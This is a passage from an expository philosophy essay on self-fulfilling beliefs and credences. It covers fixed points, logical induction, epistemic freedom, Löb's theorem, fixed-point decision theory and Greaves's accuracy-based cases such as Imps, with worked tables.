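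If Alice's credence in X were 0.3, she would be certain that it was between 0.2 and 0.4, and so certain of X, which contradicts a credence of 0.3. Every other credence except 1/2 also leads to a contradiction. If her credence is 1/2, the principle makes her certain that it lies within any range around 1/2, however narrow, but leaves open whether it is below 1/2. She can give that possibility, and so X, a probability of 1/2 without contradicting herself.

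Christiano and colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to prove that a single coherent assignment of probabilities can satisfy the principle for every sentence of a language. They presented it as a probabilistic substitute for a truth predicate, an expression meaning "is true" that applies to every sentence of the language. Alfred Tarski had proved in the 1930s that a sufficiently rich language can't define its own truth predicate. The fixed-point proof doesn't provide a way to calculate the probabilities. It also doesn't make Alice accurate. Her credence is 1/2, so X is false and her penalty is still 0.25, but she can no longer tell that she is wrong.

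A formal theory that demands more self-knowledge soon becomes inconsistent. Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022), in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, start from the usual axioms for probability, with a rule that everything the theory proves has probability 1. They then add an axiom of introspection, which says that anyone certain of a sentence is certain that she is certain of it. Let L be the sentence "I am not certain of L". The contradiction takes only a few steps:

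1. Suppose that Alice is certain of L. By the new axiom, she is certain that she is certain of it.
2. That means she is certain that L is false, so she can't be certain of L.
3. The theory has now proved that she isn't certain of L, which is what L says, so it has proved L.
4. Everything the theory proves has probability 1, so she is certain of L after all.

Cieśliński and colleagues note that the proof works only if introspection is an axiom and so has probability 1. They don't rule out that a person could always be certain of her own certainties even if the theory can't prove it. The converse principle, that anyone who is certain that she is certain of a sentence is certain of it, can be an axiom without contradiction.

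### How a market can price a sentence about its own price

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that can calculate probabilities for such sentences and improves them over time. It treats a sentence's probability as the price of a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 80% is a price of 80 cents. Each day the algorithm sets new prices, while a slower process proves theorems and so gradually settles what the shares are worth. The only condition on the prices is that no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

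Now suppose each day has its own sentence: "Today's price for this sentence is below 80 cents." If the price is below 80 cents, the sentence is true and a share in it is worth $1. Otherwise the share is worth nothing. A trader buys one share if the price is 79 cents or less and sells one if it is 81 cents or more. Between those prices, the trader's order shifts smoothly from buying to selling and is zero at 80 cents.

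| Price (cents) | The sentence is | Order | Profit (cents) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 | true | buy 1 share | 30 |
| 79 | true | buy 1 share | 21 |
| 79.9 | true | buy 0.1 share | 2.01 |
| 79.99 | true | buy 0.01 share | 0.20 |
| 80 | false | none | 0 |
| 80.1 | false | sell 0.1 share | 8.01 |
| 81 | false | sell 1 share | 81 |

If the price kept returning to 79 cents or less, this trader would make at least 21 cents each time, and the profits would grow without limit. The same would happen if it kept returning to 81 cents or more. The algorithm has to prevent this, so from some day onwards the price must stay between 79 and 81 cents. Another trader can do the same with 79.9 and 80.1 cents, and so on, so the price must get closer and closer to 80 cents. It must also get there fast enough to keep each trader's total profits limited.

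A trader who bought a whole share at every price below 80 cents and sold one at 80 cents or above would make at least 20 cents every day. The rules exclude this strategy because the order would jump from buying to selling at 80 cents. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the same work, requires a trading strategy to be a continuous function of the prices.

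Continuity also allows the algorithm to find its prices. Each day it simulates a growing collection of traders, limits what each can lose, and combines their orders. It then looks for prices at which the combined order could make almost no profit, whichever sentences turn out to be true. At $0 nobody can profit by selling, and at $1 nobody can profit by buying. Since the combined order changes continuously between those prices, there must be a suitable price, and Brouwer's theorem extends this argument to many sentences at once. Each day the algorithm allows half as much profit as the day before, so the total stays limited.

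The algorithm only has to find a price at which the traders can gain almost nothing, which it can do without determining whether the day's sentence is true. The traders' demand is continuous in the price, so a fixed-point theorem applies to it, even though the response function f has a jump and no fixed point. Over time, traders who buy below 80 cents and sell above it gain influence over the combined order, which moves the price towards 80 cents.

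The price ends up so close to 80 cents that no efficient strategy can profit from predicting which side of 80 it will fall on. The sentences also can't keep coming true 90% of the time, because a trader who bought a share every day at about 80 cents would then gain about 10 cents a day. The algorithm learns to assign a probability of nearly 100% to its price being between 79 and 81 cents, but still assigns only about 80% to its price being below 80 cents.

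On any single day the price is badly wrong, by about 20 cents if the sentence is true and about 80 cents if it is false. The errors balance only over many days, as they do for Perdomo's forecaster, who chooses partly at random. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is impractical and that its guarantees hold only in the long run. Those guarantees would be of little use to Alice if she were scanned only once.

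### Choosing what to give up

| Remedy | State it recommends for X | What it gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caie's scoring | 1/2 in X and 1 in not-X | coherence |
| Campbell-Moore's sets | 0 and 1 together | precision |
| Bowen's suspension | no settled opinion | precision |
| Brouwer and Priest's dilemma | none that is rational | the existence of an answer |
| Christiano's principle | 1/2, without knowing whether it is below 1/2 | exact self-knowledge |
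| Logical induction | a price that approaches 50 cents over many days | exact self-knowledge, and coherence except in the limit |

When Alice merely holds a credence, exact self-knowledge is the easiest of these to give up, because people don't have it anyway. Nobody can tell by introspection whether her confidence is 49.9% or 50.1%. Alice can coherently have a credence of about 1/2 while being unsure which side of 1/2 it falls on, and no other coherent state is more accurate. If the scanner makes small errors, as any real one would, that credence is also approximately right.

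This remedy doesn't work for a published forecast. Suppose a candidate will win exactly if a newspaper gives her less than a 50% chance. The editor knows what number he is printing, so he can't be unsure whether it is below 50%, and whatever he prints will be wrong. He can keep the forecast private, choose it partly at random so that his errors balance over many elections, or print what would happen under each possible forecast instead of a single number.

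## Choosing when several credences would each be right

In Greaves's example Leap, Bob is about to jump a chasm and, as with the hiker, his chance of making it equals his credence that he will. Every credence is therefore a fixed point, so solving f(x) = x, which gave Alice an answer in Promotion, doesn't single out a credence for Bob.

Bob could choose a credence based on his evidence, accuracy or what he wants. His evidence supports whichever credence he starts with. Credences near 0 or 1 get better Brier scores, but even if that should count, being certain he will fall scores as well as being certain he will land. That leaves his strong preference for landing as a basis for choosing.

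### Believing what one prefers

James let his mountaineer's need determine what to believe. He took the same view of a person whose confidence that people will like her leads them to like her. In 1989 the philosopher David Velleman argued for this sort of choice, which he called epistemic freedom. *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief* (Antill 2016) sets out the argument, using an example from Mark Johnston, and then rejects it. In the example, an eccentric millionaire offers a woman a million dollars if she believes that she will be a millionaire. She has no other prospect of becoming one, so she will be a millionaire if and only if she believes it.

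Velleman starts from the premise that rules about evidence are meant to help people reach the truth. A rule against keeping a belief without evidence does that. A rule against forming a belief without prior evidence usually does too, but not here, because the woman will have excellent evidence for her belief as soon as she forms it. So she is permitted to believe that she will be a millionaire and, by the same reasoning, permitted to believe that she won't. Velleman therefore thinks she can choose the belief she prefers.

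Bernard Williams argued that nobody can believe something just by deciding to, because a person who knew they had acquired a belief without regard to its truth couldn't go on treating it as a belief about how things are. Velleman replies, following Barbara Winters, that what matters is what sustains a belief once a person has it. The woman's wish can lead her to form the belief, and her evidence can then sustain it.

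Other philosophers, including Kopec in 2015 and Thomas Raleigh in 2017, have used such cases to argue against the uniqueness thesis, which holds that a body of evidence permits at most one attitude towards a proposition. In a version by Kopec and Michael Titelbaum, God promises to make it rain in Canberra tomorrow if you believe it will, and to keep it dry if you believe it won't. Either belief is certain to be true if you hold it, so each seems justified.

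Jackson (2026), in *The Case for Epistemic Options*, also rejects uniqueness but thinks this argument supports only a narrow range of exceptions. Few beliefs produce evidence for themselves, and fewer still produce enough of it. The small effects in the experiments on self-prediction fit that judgement. Jackson relies more on mixed evidence that is hard to add up, as when a young quarterback's statistics are excellent but the film of his games raises doubts. Still, uniqueness is a claim about all evidence, so even one odd exception would refute it.

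### A game with two right answers

Andrew Reisner used a game to argue that some reasons for belief don't come from evidence. The teaching handout *Do Self-Fulfilling Beliefs Refute Evidentialism?* (2017) sets out its rules. A computer reads a player's beliefs and, a minute later, displays a number. If there is exactly one number n that she believes will appear, the computer displays n/2 + 1 when n is zero or more, and n/2 − 1 when n is negative. Otherwise it displays 16. If she believes that just one number will appear, she is right only if that number is 2 or −2.

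Reisner argues that the player has no evidence about which number will appear, because she has none about what she is going to believe. Yet she ought to believe 2 or −2 rather than, say, 10, since believing 10 would make the computer display 6. So her reason to believe 2 or −2 must come from something other than evidence.

One difficulty raised in the handout is that the player has safe options Reisner at first overlooked. If she believes only that some even number will appear, the computer displays 16 and she is right. Another is that her reason for believing that 2 will appear changes once she believes it. At first her reason is that the belief would be true if she had it, but afterwards it is that she has the belief and the computer responds to it, which is ordinary evidence.

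The handout suggests that perhaps she should just follow her evidence from moment to moment. When she has no belief about a particular number, she has evidence for 16. Once she believes 16, she has evidence for 9, and after that for 5.5, 3.75 and so on. In the handout she gives up and starts again, but these numbers approach 2, an attracting fixed point. So if she starts with no belief and keeps going, her evidence favours 2 over −2. This method doesn't help Bob choose, because in Leap following his evidence would leave any credence unchanged.

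### The charge of bootstrapping

Paul Grice objected in 1971 that nobody could reach a self-fulfilling belief by considering the evidence for it. Suppose a man will go to London only if he accepts that he will go. Good evidence that he will go would have to include the fact that he accepts it. His wife can notice that he accepts it and conclude that he will go, but he would have to accept it before he had good evidence for it.

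The charge seems to lead to a stronger conclusion, that the woman with the millionaire's offer ought to believe that she won't be rich. She doesn't yet believe that she will be, and if she must believe it to become rich, her lack of belief looks like evidence that she won't.

Tal and Silva reach that result in two steps, starting from a theory that ties rational belief to evidence. On this theory, if her other evidence is evenly balanced, the woman should first withhold judgement. She can then see that she doesn't believe the claim, infer that it is false, and come to disbelieve it. They find this hard to accept, because she knew all along that believing the claim would make her right. They therefore consider a different rule, which requires only that her evidence put her in a position to know the claim. Under that rule, she may believe either that she will be rich or that she won't.

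Antill thinks the bootstrapping charge comes from a mistaken picture of deliberation as a calculation whose inputs are all available before it begins. In the woman's case, the important input is what she will believe when she finishes deliberating. She can't have that input at the beginning, but this is no evidence that she will lack it later.

But when she tries to take it into account, she reasons in a circle. To find out whether she will be rich, she has to find out whether she believes that she will be. Following Gareth Evans, Antill holds that a person answers a question about what she believes by considering whether the thing is true, so she is back at the first question. Antill concludes that her evidence supports neither belief nor disbelief. It doesn't support suspending judgement either, because she would first have to conclude that the evidence is balanced, and she hasn't concluded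 anything. Tal and Silva's two steps treat her lack of belief as a fact she can observe, but on Antill's view she is still deciding whether to believe.

### True beliefs and true propositions

Velleman proposes letting preferences decide what to believe where the evidence leaves a gap. Antill objects that this confuses two aims, acquiring a true belief and believing what is true. Usually they go together, since the way to make sure that your belief about the population of France will be true is to find out the population. But the woman already knows that whatever she believes about her future wealth will be true, and she still doesn't know whether she will be rich. A reason that showed she would be rich would also show that the opposite was false. Her reason for thinking that either answer will be correct rules out neither, so it can't justify giving one rather than the other.

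Antill nevertheless agrees with Velleman about what she should believe. When a belief is self-fulfilling, Antill argues, a person should believe whatever would be best if true, and she makes an epistemic mistake if she doesn't. The argument depends on distinguishing the benefits of having a belief from the benefits of what is believed. If someone paid Bob to believe that he would fall, the payment would be a benefit of having the belief. If he believed that he would land, the benefit of what he believed would be that landing would save his life. Antill thinks that only the second sort of benefit can justify the belief, because someone who knows that the outcome depends on her belief can decide what is to be true instead of discovering it. That decision is similar to an intention.

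Muralidharan (2021), in *Permissivism and self-fulfilling propositions*, defends uniqueness more directly, arguing that epistemic rationality is about tracking truths that don't depend on the mind, so it doesn't govern beliefs that make themselves true. The paper argues that forming such beliefs feels different from forming other beliefs, follows different norms and bears a different relation to evidence. On this view, Bob's choice of confidence may be sensible or foolish, but it can't be a counterexample to uniqueness, which is a thesis about what evidence permits.

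The restriction seems too broad. If Bob's chance were 0.95x + 0.04, it would still depend heavily on his credence, but only a credence of 0.8 would equal the chance, and anyone assessing his beliefs would call 0.3 a mistake. The response function itself doesn't depend on Bob's credence. He can have evidence about it, and that evidence rules out every credence that isn't a fixed point. In Leap every credence is a fixed point, so the evidence rules out none. Evidence can therefore narrow self-fulfilling credences to the fixed points, and Muralidharan's claim is plausible for the choice among them. Whether to call that choice epistemic, as Antill does, seems to matter less than how to make it.

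### The toothbrush

Some beliefs seem irrational even though they would make themselves true. Marxen's *On the Epistemic Rationality and Significance of Self-Fulfilling Beliefs* gives the example of someone who won't need a new toothbrush for another month. It would be absurd for her to believe strongly that she will never use her present one again, even though she knows that this belief would lead her to throw it away and so make the belief true.

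Marxen supports this verdict with the principle that if it is rational to believe something, it is rational to act as though it is probably true. Friedrich's workdays are almost always fine, but if he firmly believes that a day will be terrible, he becomes depressed and the day is terrible. After a terrible day, he has to see his therapist during the next day's lunch break, and tomorrow he is supposed to have lunch with his inflexible in-laws. If it were rational for him to believe that today will be terrible, it would be rational to cancel the lunch and buy them an expensive present to make up for it. Doing so is plainly not rational, since a terrible day is unlikely.

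This shows that being true if believed isn't enough to make a belief rational. But a terrible day is unlikely partly because Friedrich expects not to believe he will have one. If Bob has no idea how confident he will be when he jumps, his evidence doesn't make success improbable in the same way, and Marxen's argument doesn't settle what he should believe. Someone who chooses among self-fulfilling beliefs according to what she wants will also usually end up with the beliefs Marxen favors, because Friedrich doesn't want a terrible day and nobody wants to waste a toothbrush.

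Marxen, in *Closing the Case on Self-Fulfilling Beliefs*, argues that two popular principles clash. One is that whatever is likely if believed is rational to believe. The other is a closure principle, that adding an alternative to something rational to believe gives something else that is rational to believe. The clash can be set out with the toothbrush and two further assumptions, at steps 6 and 7:

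1. What is likely to be true if a person believes it is rational for her to believe.
2. If she believed that she would never use the toothbrush again, this would very likely be true.
3. So it is rational for her to believe it.
4. If it is rational to believe A, it is rational to believe "A or B".
5. So it is rational for her to believe that either she will never use the toothbrush again or a certain coin will land heads ten times in a row.
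6. If she believed only this either-or claim, she wouldn't throw the toothbrush away, so the claim would remain very unlikely.
7. It isn't rational to believe something that is very unlikely and would remain so if one believed it.

Steps 6 and 7 contradict step 5. Marxen keeps the closure principle and gives up step 1, concluding that rationality is a guide to what is true independently of our beliefs, not to acquiring true beliefs.

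Silva (2023), in *Self-Fulfilling Beliefs*, replies that it is rational to form and hold at least some such beliefs without strong evidence, and that this is compatible with a compelling closure principle. One way to reconcile the two is to apply step 4 only to beliefs a person actually has. If the woman believes she will never use the toothbrush again, she throws it away, which makes the either-or claim very likely, so she can safely infer it. Nothing follows about a woman who believes only the either-or claim.

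The clash is even easier to avoid for credences. A coherent person can't be more confident of A than of "A or B". If we assess the woman's credences together, one self-consistent set gives both claims a low credence and another gives both a high one, and closure holds in each. The example on its own is therefore a better objection than the closure argument.

### A belief that nobody chooses

Certain idealised reasoners would have no choice about a self-fulfilling belief. In *Forever Undecided* (1987) the logician Raymond Smullyan imagined a patient whose doctor says that a cure works if the patient believes it will. The patient trusts the doctor, but sees no reason to think he will ever believe in the cure. Smullyan showed that, under certain assumptions, he will come to believe in it by logic alone. The assumptions are that the patient

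- believes every logical consequence of his beliefs;
- believes that he believes something whenever he does believe it;
- knows that he is like this;
- regards some statement K as equivalent to "if I ever believe K, the cure will work".

The last assumption sounds contrived, but languages that can express basic arithmetic contain such statements. Smullyan's setting is an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose a native tells the patient, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, the cure will work." Then K is the claim that the native is a knight, and the patient can reason as follows:

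1. Suppose I come to believe K. I will then believe what the native said, that if I believe K, the cure will work.
2. I will also believe that I believe K. So I will believe that the cure will work.
3. By the doctor's statement, the cure will then work. So if I ever believe K, the cure will work.
4. That is what the native said, so he is a knight, and K is true.
5. Now I believe K. So, by step 3, the cure will work.

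This is a version of a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. If a formal theory of arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S. The theorem bears on Grice's charge because the patient never assumes that he already believes in the cure. He reaches that belief by valid steps from what the doctor and the native told him.

In the Canberra case, the same reasoning leads to a contradiction. The patient would accept both "if I believe it will rain, it will" and "if I believe it won't rain, it won't", and applying the theorem to each would make him believe both that it will rain and that it won't. The online essay *On decision-prediction fixed points* warns that the many truths of this form could lead to contradictory beliefs. It adds that the theorem only forces a belief eventually, so a reasoner who takes time to work things out can choose the most productive belief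 in the meantime. But in the Canberra case waiting only delays the contradiction, so the patient has to give up one of the assumptions. People don't meet the first assumption anyway, since nobody believes all the consequences of her beliefs. A person can therefore accept God's offer without contradicting herself, but Smullyan's proof then no longer settles what she will believe.

### Fixed-point decision theory

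The views of James, Velleman and Antill suggest a simple rule for credences. Abram Demski set one out in 2023 under the name fixed-point decision theory, crediting Scott Garrabrant and several others with the ideas. It has two parts:

- Consider only credences that are fixed points of the response function, as one believes it to be.
- Among these, choose the one with the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

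In the general case, a fixed point is a set of credences about everything. Demski also requires the response function to be continuous, so that Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point.

Suppose a woman's credence that she will lie awake tonight is x, and her chance of lying awake is f(x) = 1.8x − x². The fixed points are 0 and 0.8. A good night is worth 100 to her and a night awake is worth nothing.

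| Credence that she will lie awake | Chance that she will | Fixed point? | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | yes | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | no | 83 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | no | 35 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | yes | 20 |
| 1 | 0.80 | no | 20 |

The rule tells her to be certain that she will sleep. If she were on a night shift and had to stay awake, it would instead choose a credence of 0.8 that she will stay awake. A credence of 0.9 would be slightly better for her, because it would raise her chance of staying awake to 81%. The rule excludes that credence because 0.9 isn't 0.81, whereas wishful thinking would allow it. In Leap the rule excludes no credence, and Bob should be certain that he will land.

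### Learning where the fixed points are

The rule assumes that the woman knows her response function. Demski is pessimistic about whether someone who uses the rule could learn that function. In the example, the good fixed point is repelling, because the slope of f there is 1.8. If her credence that she will lie awake is 1%, she will lie awake on 1.8% of nights. If she keeps revising her credence to match, it reaches 17% after five rounds and 77% after ten. The bad fixed point, where the slope is 0.2, is attracting.

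Demski pictures rival hypotheses as traders in a market like the one in logical induction, with the agent's credence as the price. Suppose one trader knows about the good fixed point and pushes the price from 10p down to 5p by selling shares that pay £1 if the woman lies awake. Her chance of lying awake is then 8.75%, so the trader loses 3.75p on average for each share sold at 5p. Even if the trader gets the price to zero, it gains nothing by keeping it there. Traders who push towards the attracting point make money, because a share bought at 70p is worth 77p on average.

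A false hypothesis can also permanently hide a good fixed point. Suppose the woman gives some weight to the hypothesis that her chance of lying awake is always halfway between her credence and 0.8. At a credence of 0, this hypothesis predicts a 40% chance, whereas the true function gives 0. She takes the weighted average of the two hypotheses and looks for a fixed point. However little weight she gives the false one, the only fixed point left is 0.8. Both hypotheses predict 80% there, so she can't learn which is right from any number of bad nights.

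If someone designs the thing that responds to the credence, such as a robot's motor, they can make the good fixed points attracting. Demski objects that the motor then partly determines the decision. Demski also considers biasing the credences towards good outcomes, but then they would no longer match the chances, and anyone who noticed the bias could correct for it.

In the discussion that followed, one commenter saw nothing wrong with settling for attracting fixed points, and sketched how an agent could use them to learn which of two systems it controlled and which was a coin toss. Settling for them is reasonable when controlling a robot's motor, but it would leave the woman awake four nights out of five. Another commenter compared undiscovered fixed points to any other untested possibility. For example, a handstand under the full moon might bring about utopia, but no one will find out,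 and we don't usually count that against a theory of rational choice. Demski accepted the comparison but still wished the difficulty didn't exist.

The same critic thought that an agent could find repelling points by looking for a region where credences are pushed outwards on every side, since it must contain a fixed point. The critic also thought that once the agent adopts the right credence, hypotheses that deny it will make bad predictions and lose influence. Demski answered that exploration can't confirm a fixed point the agent doesn't already believe in, unless the agent adopts credences that it expects to be wrong. Both points apply to the woman who can't sleep. A week at a credence of 0 would bring seven good nights, which are about 36 times as likely under the true hypothesis as under the false one. But as long as she gives the false one any weight, she thinks she has some chance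 of lying awake even at a credence of 0, so the rule doesn't allow her to try it.

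## Whether to choose the credence with the highest expected accuracy

Bob could set aside what he wants and choose the credence he can expect to be closest to the truth once he has it. Philosophers who take this approach treat adopting a credence somewhat like placing a bet, with accuracy in place of money. People can't adopt credences at will, but one can still ask which credence would have been best to adopt, and criticise someone whose credence was worse.

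Well-known arguments for probabilism and conditionalization rest on accuracy. The argument for probabilism, which Caie attacked, is that an incoherent set of credences always has a more accurate coherent rival. The argument for conditionalization is that a coherent person who is about to receive evidence expects to be most accurate if she plans to conditionalize on it. If accuracy justifies these rules, it should presumably give sensible answers in Bob's case too. In 2013 Hilary Greaves tested this on five cases, including Promotion, Leap and the story of Dennis, who wonders whether he is arrogant.

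### Three ways to calculate it

Let p stand for a person's present credences, q for credences she might adopt, and s for a possible state of the world. U(s, q) is the accuracy of q in s, which here is minus the Brier penalty, so the best possible value is 0. The evidential formula for the expected accuracy of q is

Σ p(s, given that I adopt q) × U(s, q),

where Σ means that one adds up the results for all the states. The causal formula is

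Σ p(s would be the case if I adopted q) × U(s, q).

The weights in the evidential formula change if adopting q is evidence about how things are, whereas those in the causal formula change only if adopting q would affect how things are.

In Promotion, Alice's confidence affects her chance, so the two formulas agree. If she adopts q, her chance is 1 − q, and her expected accuracy is

−(1 − q)(1 − q)² − q × q² = −(1 − q)³ − q³.

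This is −1 if she is certain either way, −0.37 at credences of 0.3 and 0.7, and −0.25 at 1/2, where it peaks. The most accurate credence is therefore also the fixed point. In Leap, Bob's chance is q and his expected accuracy is

−q(1 − q)² − (1 − q)q² = −q(1 − q).

Expected accuracy is −0.25 at a credence of 1/2 and 0 at credences of 0 and 1. Bob should therefore be certain that he will land or certain that he will fall.

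In Promotion, the credence with the highest expected accuracy is the fixed point, but this depends on the symmetry of the case. Suppose a patient's chance of recovering is 0.6 + 0.25q, where q is her credence that she will recover. The only fixed point is 0.8, with an expected penalty of 0.16. If she adopts 0.95 instead, her chance is only about 0.84, but her expected penalty falls to about 0.149. Her extra confidence makes the outcome more predictable, and this more than makes up for the gap of 11 percentage points between her credence and her chance, so if she cared only about accuracy, she would choose to be overconfident.

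Dennis's credence doesn't affect how arrogant he is, so the formulas disagree in his case. If he uses the evidential formula, he calculates as Alice does and arrives at 1/2. Suppose instead that he uses the causal formula and starts with a credence of 0.3 that he is arrogant. The expected accuracy of q is then −0.3(1 − q)² − 0.7q², which is highest at q = 0.3, so he should keep that credence. But when he notices that his credence is 0.3, his rule about arrogant people implies that he is 70% likely to be arrogant, so he moves to 0.7. By the causal formula, he should now stay at 0.7, but when he notices that this is his credence, he moves back to 0.3.

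Greaves's third theory avoids this by adapting deliberational decision theory, an idea from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. While a person is deliberating, her opinion about which credence she will end up with is evidence. She uses the causal formula to find the best option, becomes more confident that she will choose it, takes this as new evidence, and calculates again. She can stop only when the option she expects to choose is also the best by her current credences. Dennis can stop only at a credence of 1/2.

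### Embezzlement

In Greaves's fourth case, Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague has embezzled money. The colleague had a chance to tamper with files containing n statements about other matters. He is very good at predicting what Charlie will believe, and if he predicted that her credence in his guilt would be x, there was a chance of x that he scrambled the files. To scramble them, he would have tossed a coin for each statement to decide whether to replace it with its negation. Charlie has now read the files. If he left them alone, every statement is true, and if he scrambled them, each statement is as likely to be false as true. She must choose a credence in his guilt and a credence in each statement.

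Suppose for simplicity that his predictions are always right. If Charlie is certain of his guilt, the files are scrambled. Her best option is then a credence of 1/2 in each statement, with a penalty of 1/4 each, or 2.5 in total for ten statements. If her credence in his guilt is 0, the files are intact and she can be correctly certain of every statement in them. Her only penalty is 1, for her mistake about him. On the evidential theory, she should therefore be certain that he is innocent, although she has conclusive evidence that he isn't.

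On the causal theory, she should stay certain of his guilt, because nothing she believes now can unscramble the files. But if she began by thinking there was a 20% chance that he had scrambled them, she should also have a credence of 0.9 in each statement, which is odd because her certainty about his guilt is a sign that he did scramble them. On the deliberational theory, she takes that sign into account and ends up certain of his guilt with a credence of 1/2 in each statement, which seems right.

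### Imps

The causal and deliberational theories avoid the mistake about guilt only because the colleague has already acted. In Greaves's last case, the person's credence affects what happens next. Emily is walking in a garden and sees a child playing on the grass in front of her. A nearby summerhouse holds n more children, who can read her mind. Each of them will come out in a minute with a chance of 1 − x/2, where x is her credence that there is a child in front of her. Each therefore has an even chance of coming out if she is certain that the child is there, and they will all come out if she is certain that no child is there.

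Whatever x is, her best credence about each summerhouse child is the chance that this child will come out, which gives an expected penalty of (x/2)(1 − x/2). Her total expected penalty is

(1 − x)² + n(x/2)(1 − x/2).

With ten children in the summerhouse, the figures are:

| Credence that a child is in front of her | Chance that each other child comes out | Penalty for the child in view | Penalty for the ten others | Total |
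| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 2.40 | 2.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.88 | 2.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 1.29 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Denying that there is a child in front of her, when she can plainly see one, adds 1 to Emily's expected inaccuracy and subtracts n/4, where n is the number of children in the summerhouse. If n is less than four, she minimizes her expected inaccuracy by being certain that the child in front of her is there. If n is exactly four, every credence gives the same total, and if n is more than four, she does best to be certain that the child isn't there. Greaves calls this an epistemic bribe.

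The bribe works on all three theories, because Emily's credence really would bring the children out. Joyce and Weatherson (2019), in *Accuracy and the Imps*, note that Imps is the only one of the five cases that causes trouble for every version. The table lists the credences each theory recommends, assuming more than four statements or children:

| Case | Evidential | Causal | Deliberational |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
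| Promotion | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Leap | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Arrogance | 1/2 | whatever he starts with | 1/2 |
| Embezzlement (guilt) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Imps (child in view) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Greaves felt torn about whether Emily should accept the bribe. Most philosophers who have replied think accepting it would be irrational, at least in the sense that concerns evidence and truth. They then have to explain why without undermining the accuracy-based arguments for probabilism and conditionalization.

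### Counting every proposition

Joyce and Weatherson argue that the bribe looks good only because Greaves scores Emily on too few propositions. Emily also has a credence in "there is a child in front of me if and only if the first summerhouse child comes out". If she believes her eyes, her credence in this is 1/2, which is also its chance. If she takes the bribe, her credence is 0, although the proposition is certain to be true. The bribe makes her credences in some other combinations more accurate, such as "the first two summerhouse children both come out", so finding the overall effect requires scoring every proposition that can be built from the original eleven.

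There is an independent reason to score people this way. Suppose one forecaster expects a single storm next week and puts it at 75% likely on Wednesday and 25% on Thursday, while another puts the chance of a storm at 0% every day. The storm comes on Thursday. The daily penalties add up to 1.125 for the forecaster who expected a storm and only 1 for the one who didn't. The daily scores leave out whether there would be a storm that week, which only the first forecaster got right.

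With ten children in the summerhouse, Emily's average penalty over all the propositions is about 0.25 if she believes her eyes and 0.5 if she takes the bribe. The worst penalty a coherent person can get is 0.5, which comes from being certain of a false complete description of the garden. Joyce and Weatherson prove that taking the bribe also scores worse under many scoring rules other than Brier's.

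But the proof covers only the full bribe, in which Emily becomes certain of a falsehood. A partial bribe still pays. If Emily lowers her credence to 0.4, each summerhouse child has an 80% chance of coming out. If she treats the children as independent of one another, her scores are:

| Credence that a child is in front of her | Total penalty on the eleven propositions | Average penalty on all propositions |
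| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.50 | 0.2498 |
| 0.4 | 1.96 | 0.2485 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.5000 |

The gain in the last column is tiny, but a theory on which only accuracy counts has to rank 0.4 above 1. Joyce and Weatherson admit that taking bribes of this general kind may increase overall accuracy. In their example, a woman has credences of 0.9 and 0.5 in two propositions and can make the second certain by raising her credence in the first to 0.91. They add that the intuition against taking such a small bribe is weaker than the one against taking the bribe in Imps. That is fair for a change of one percentage point, but Emily would be doubting the existence of a child she can see. Scoring every proposition leaves the arguments for probabilism and conditionalization intact, but it doesn't fully block Imps.

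### Judging the state instead of the act

Konek and Levinstein reject bribes of every size. They distinguish the act of coming to have a credence from the state of having it, and illustrate the difference with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list, followed by a detective who writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the record. Actions are good if they make the world fit our desires, as the man's purchases should fit his list, while credences are good if they fit the world, as the detective's record should fit the purchases.

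On this view, one should judge q by a formula whose weights don't depend on whether anyone adopts q:

Σ p(s) × U(s, q).

Suppose Emily takes the bribe. She has conclusive evidence that the child is there and knows that the others are coming out, so she must regard certainty in all eleven propositions as more accurate than her own credences. She couldn't reach that state, because if she believed the child was there, the others might stay inside. But Konek and Levinstein hold that a person is irrational if, given her evidence, she ought to prefer some other state to her own. If Emily believes what she sees, there is no other state that she ought to prefer.

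Konek and Levinstein don't deny that a person who cared only about accuracy would have a reason to take the bribe. She might also have a reason to build the Large Hadron Collider or read her sister's diary, since either would make her credences more accurate. Nobody thinks that leaving the diary alone is a failure to respond to evidence. They think Emily's reason for taking the bribe is practical in the same way.

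Konek and Levinstein assume that a person knows her own credences and defers to chances she knows. Given these assumptions, their rule permits exactly the fixed points. It allows only 1/2 in Promotion and every credence in Leap, and it excludes the patient's 0.95. If Alice's boss uses a sharp cut-off, there is no fixed point, so every credence is irrational. They accept this and compare Alice to a woman choosing between two buttons that pay money, where a sensor reads her preferences and makes whichever button she prefers pay less. She too will be irrational whatever she prefers, and they blame this on the world rather than on the theory.

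The usual accuracy arguments for probabilism and conditionalization use weights that don't depend on which credences a person adopts, so their mathematics still holds. It is less clear whether the arguments still give anyone a reason to follow the rules.

### Carr's dilemma

Carr makes this point in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* with a case like Leap. A perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells a student that her chance of doing a handstand will equal her credence that she will do it. Before the teacher spoke, the student's credence in success, conditional on the teacher's claim, was 1/2. Conditionalization therefore requires her credence to be 1/2 now. But both the evidential and the causal formulas favour certainty of either success or failure, so maximising expected accuracy in either sense conflicts with conditionalization.

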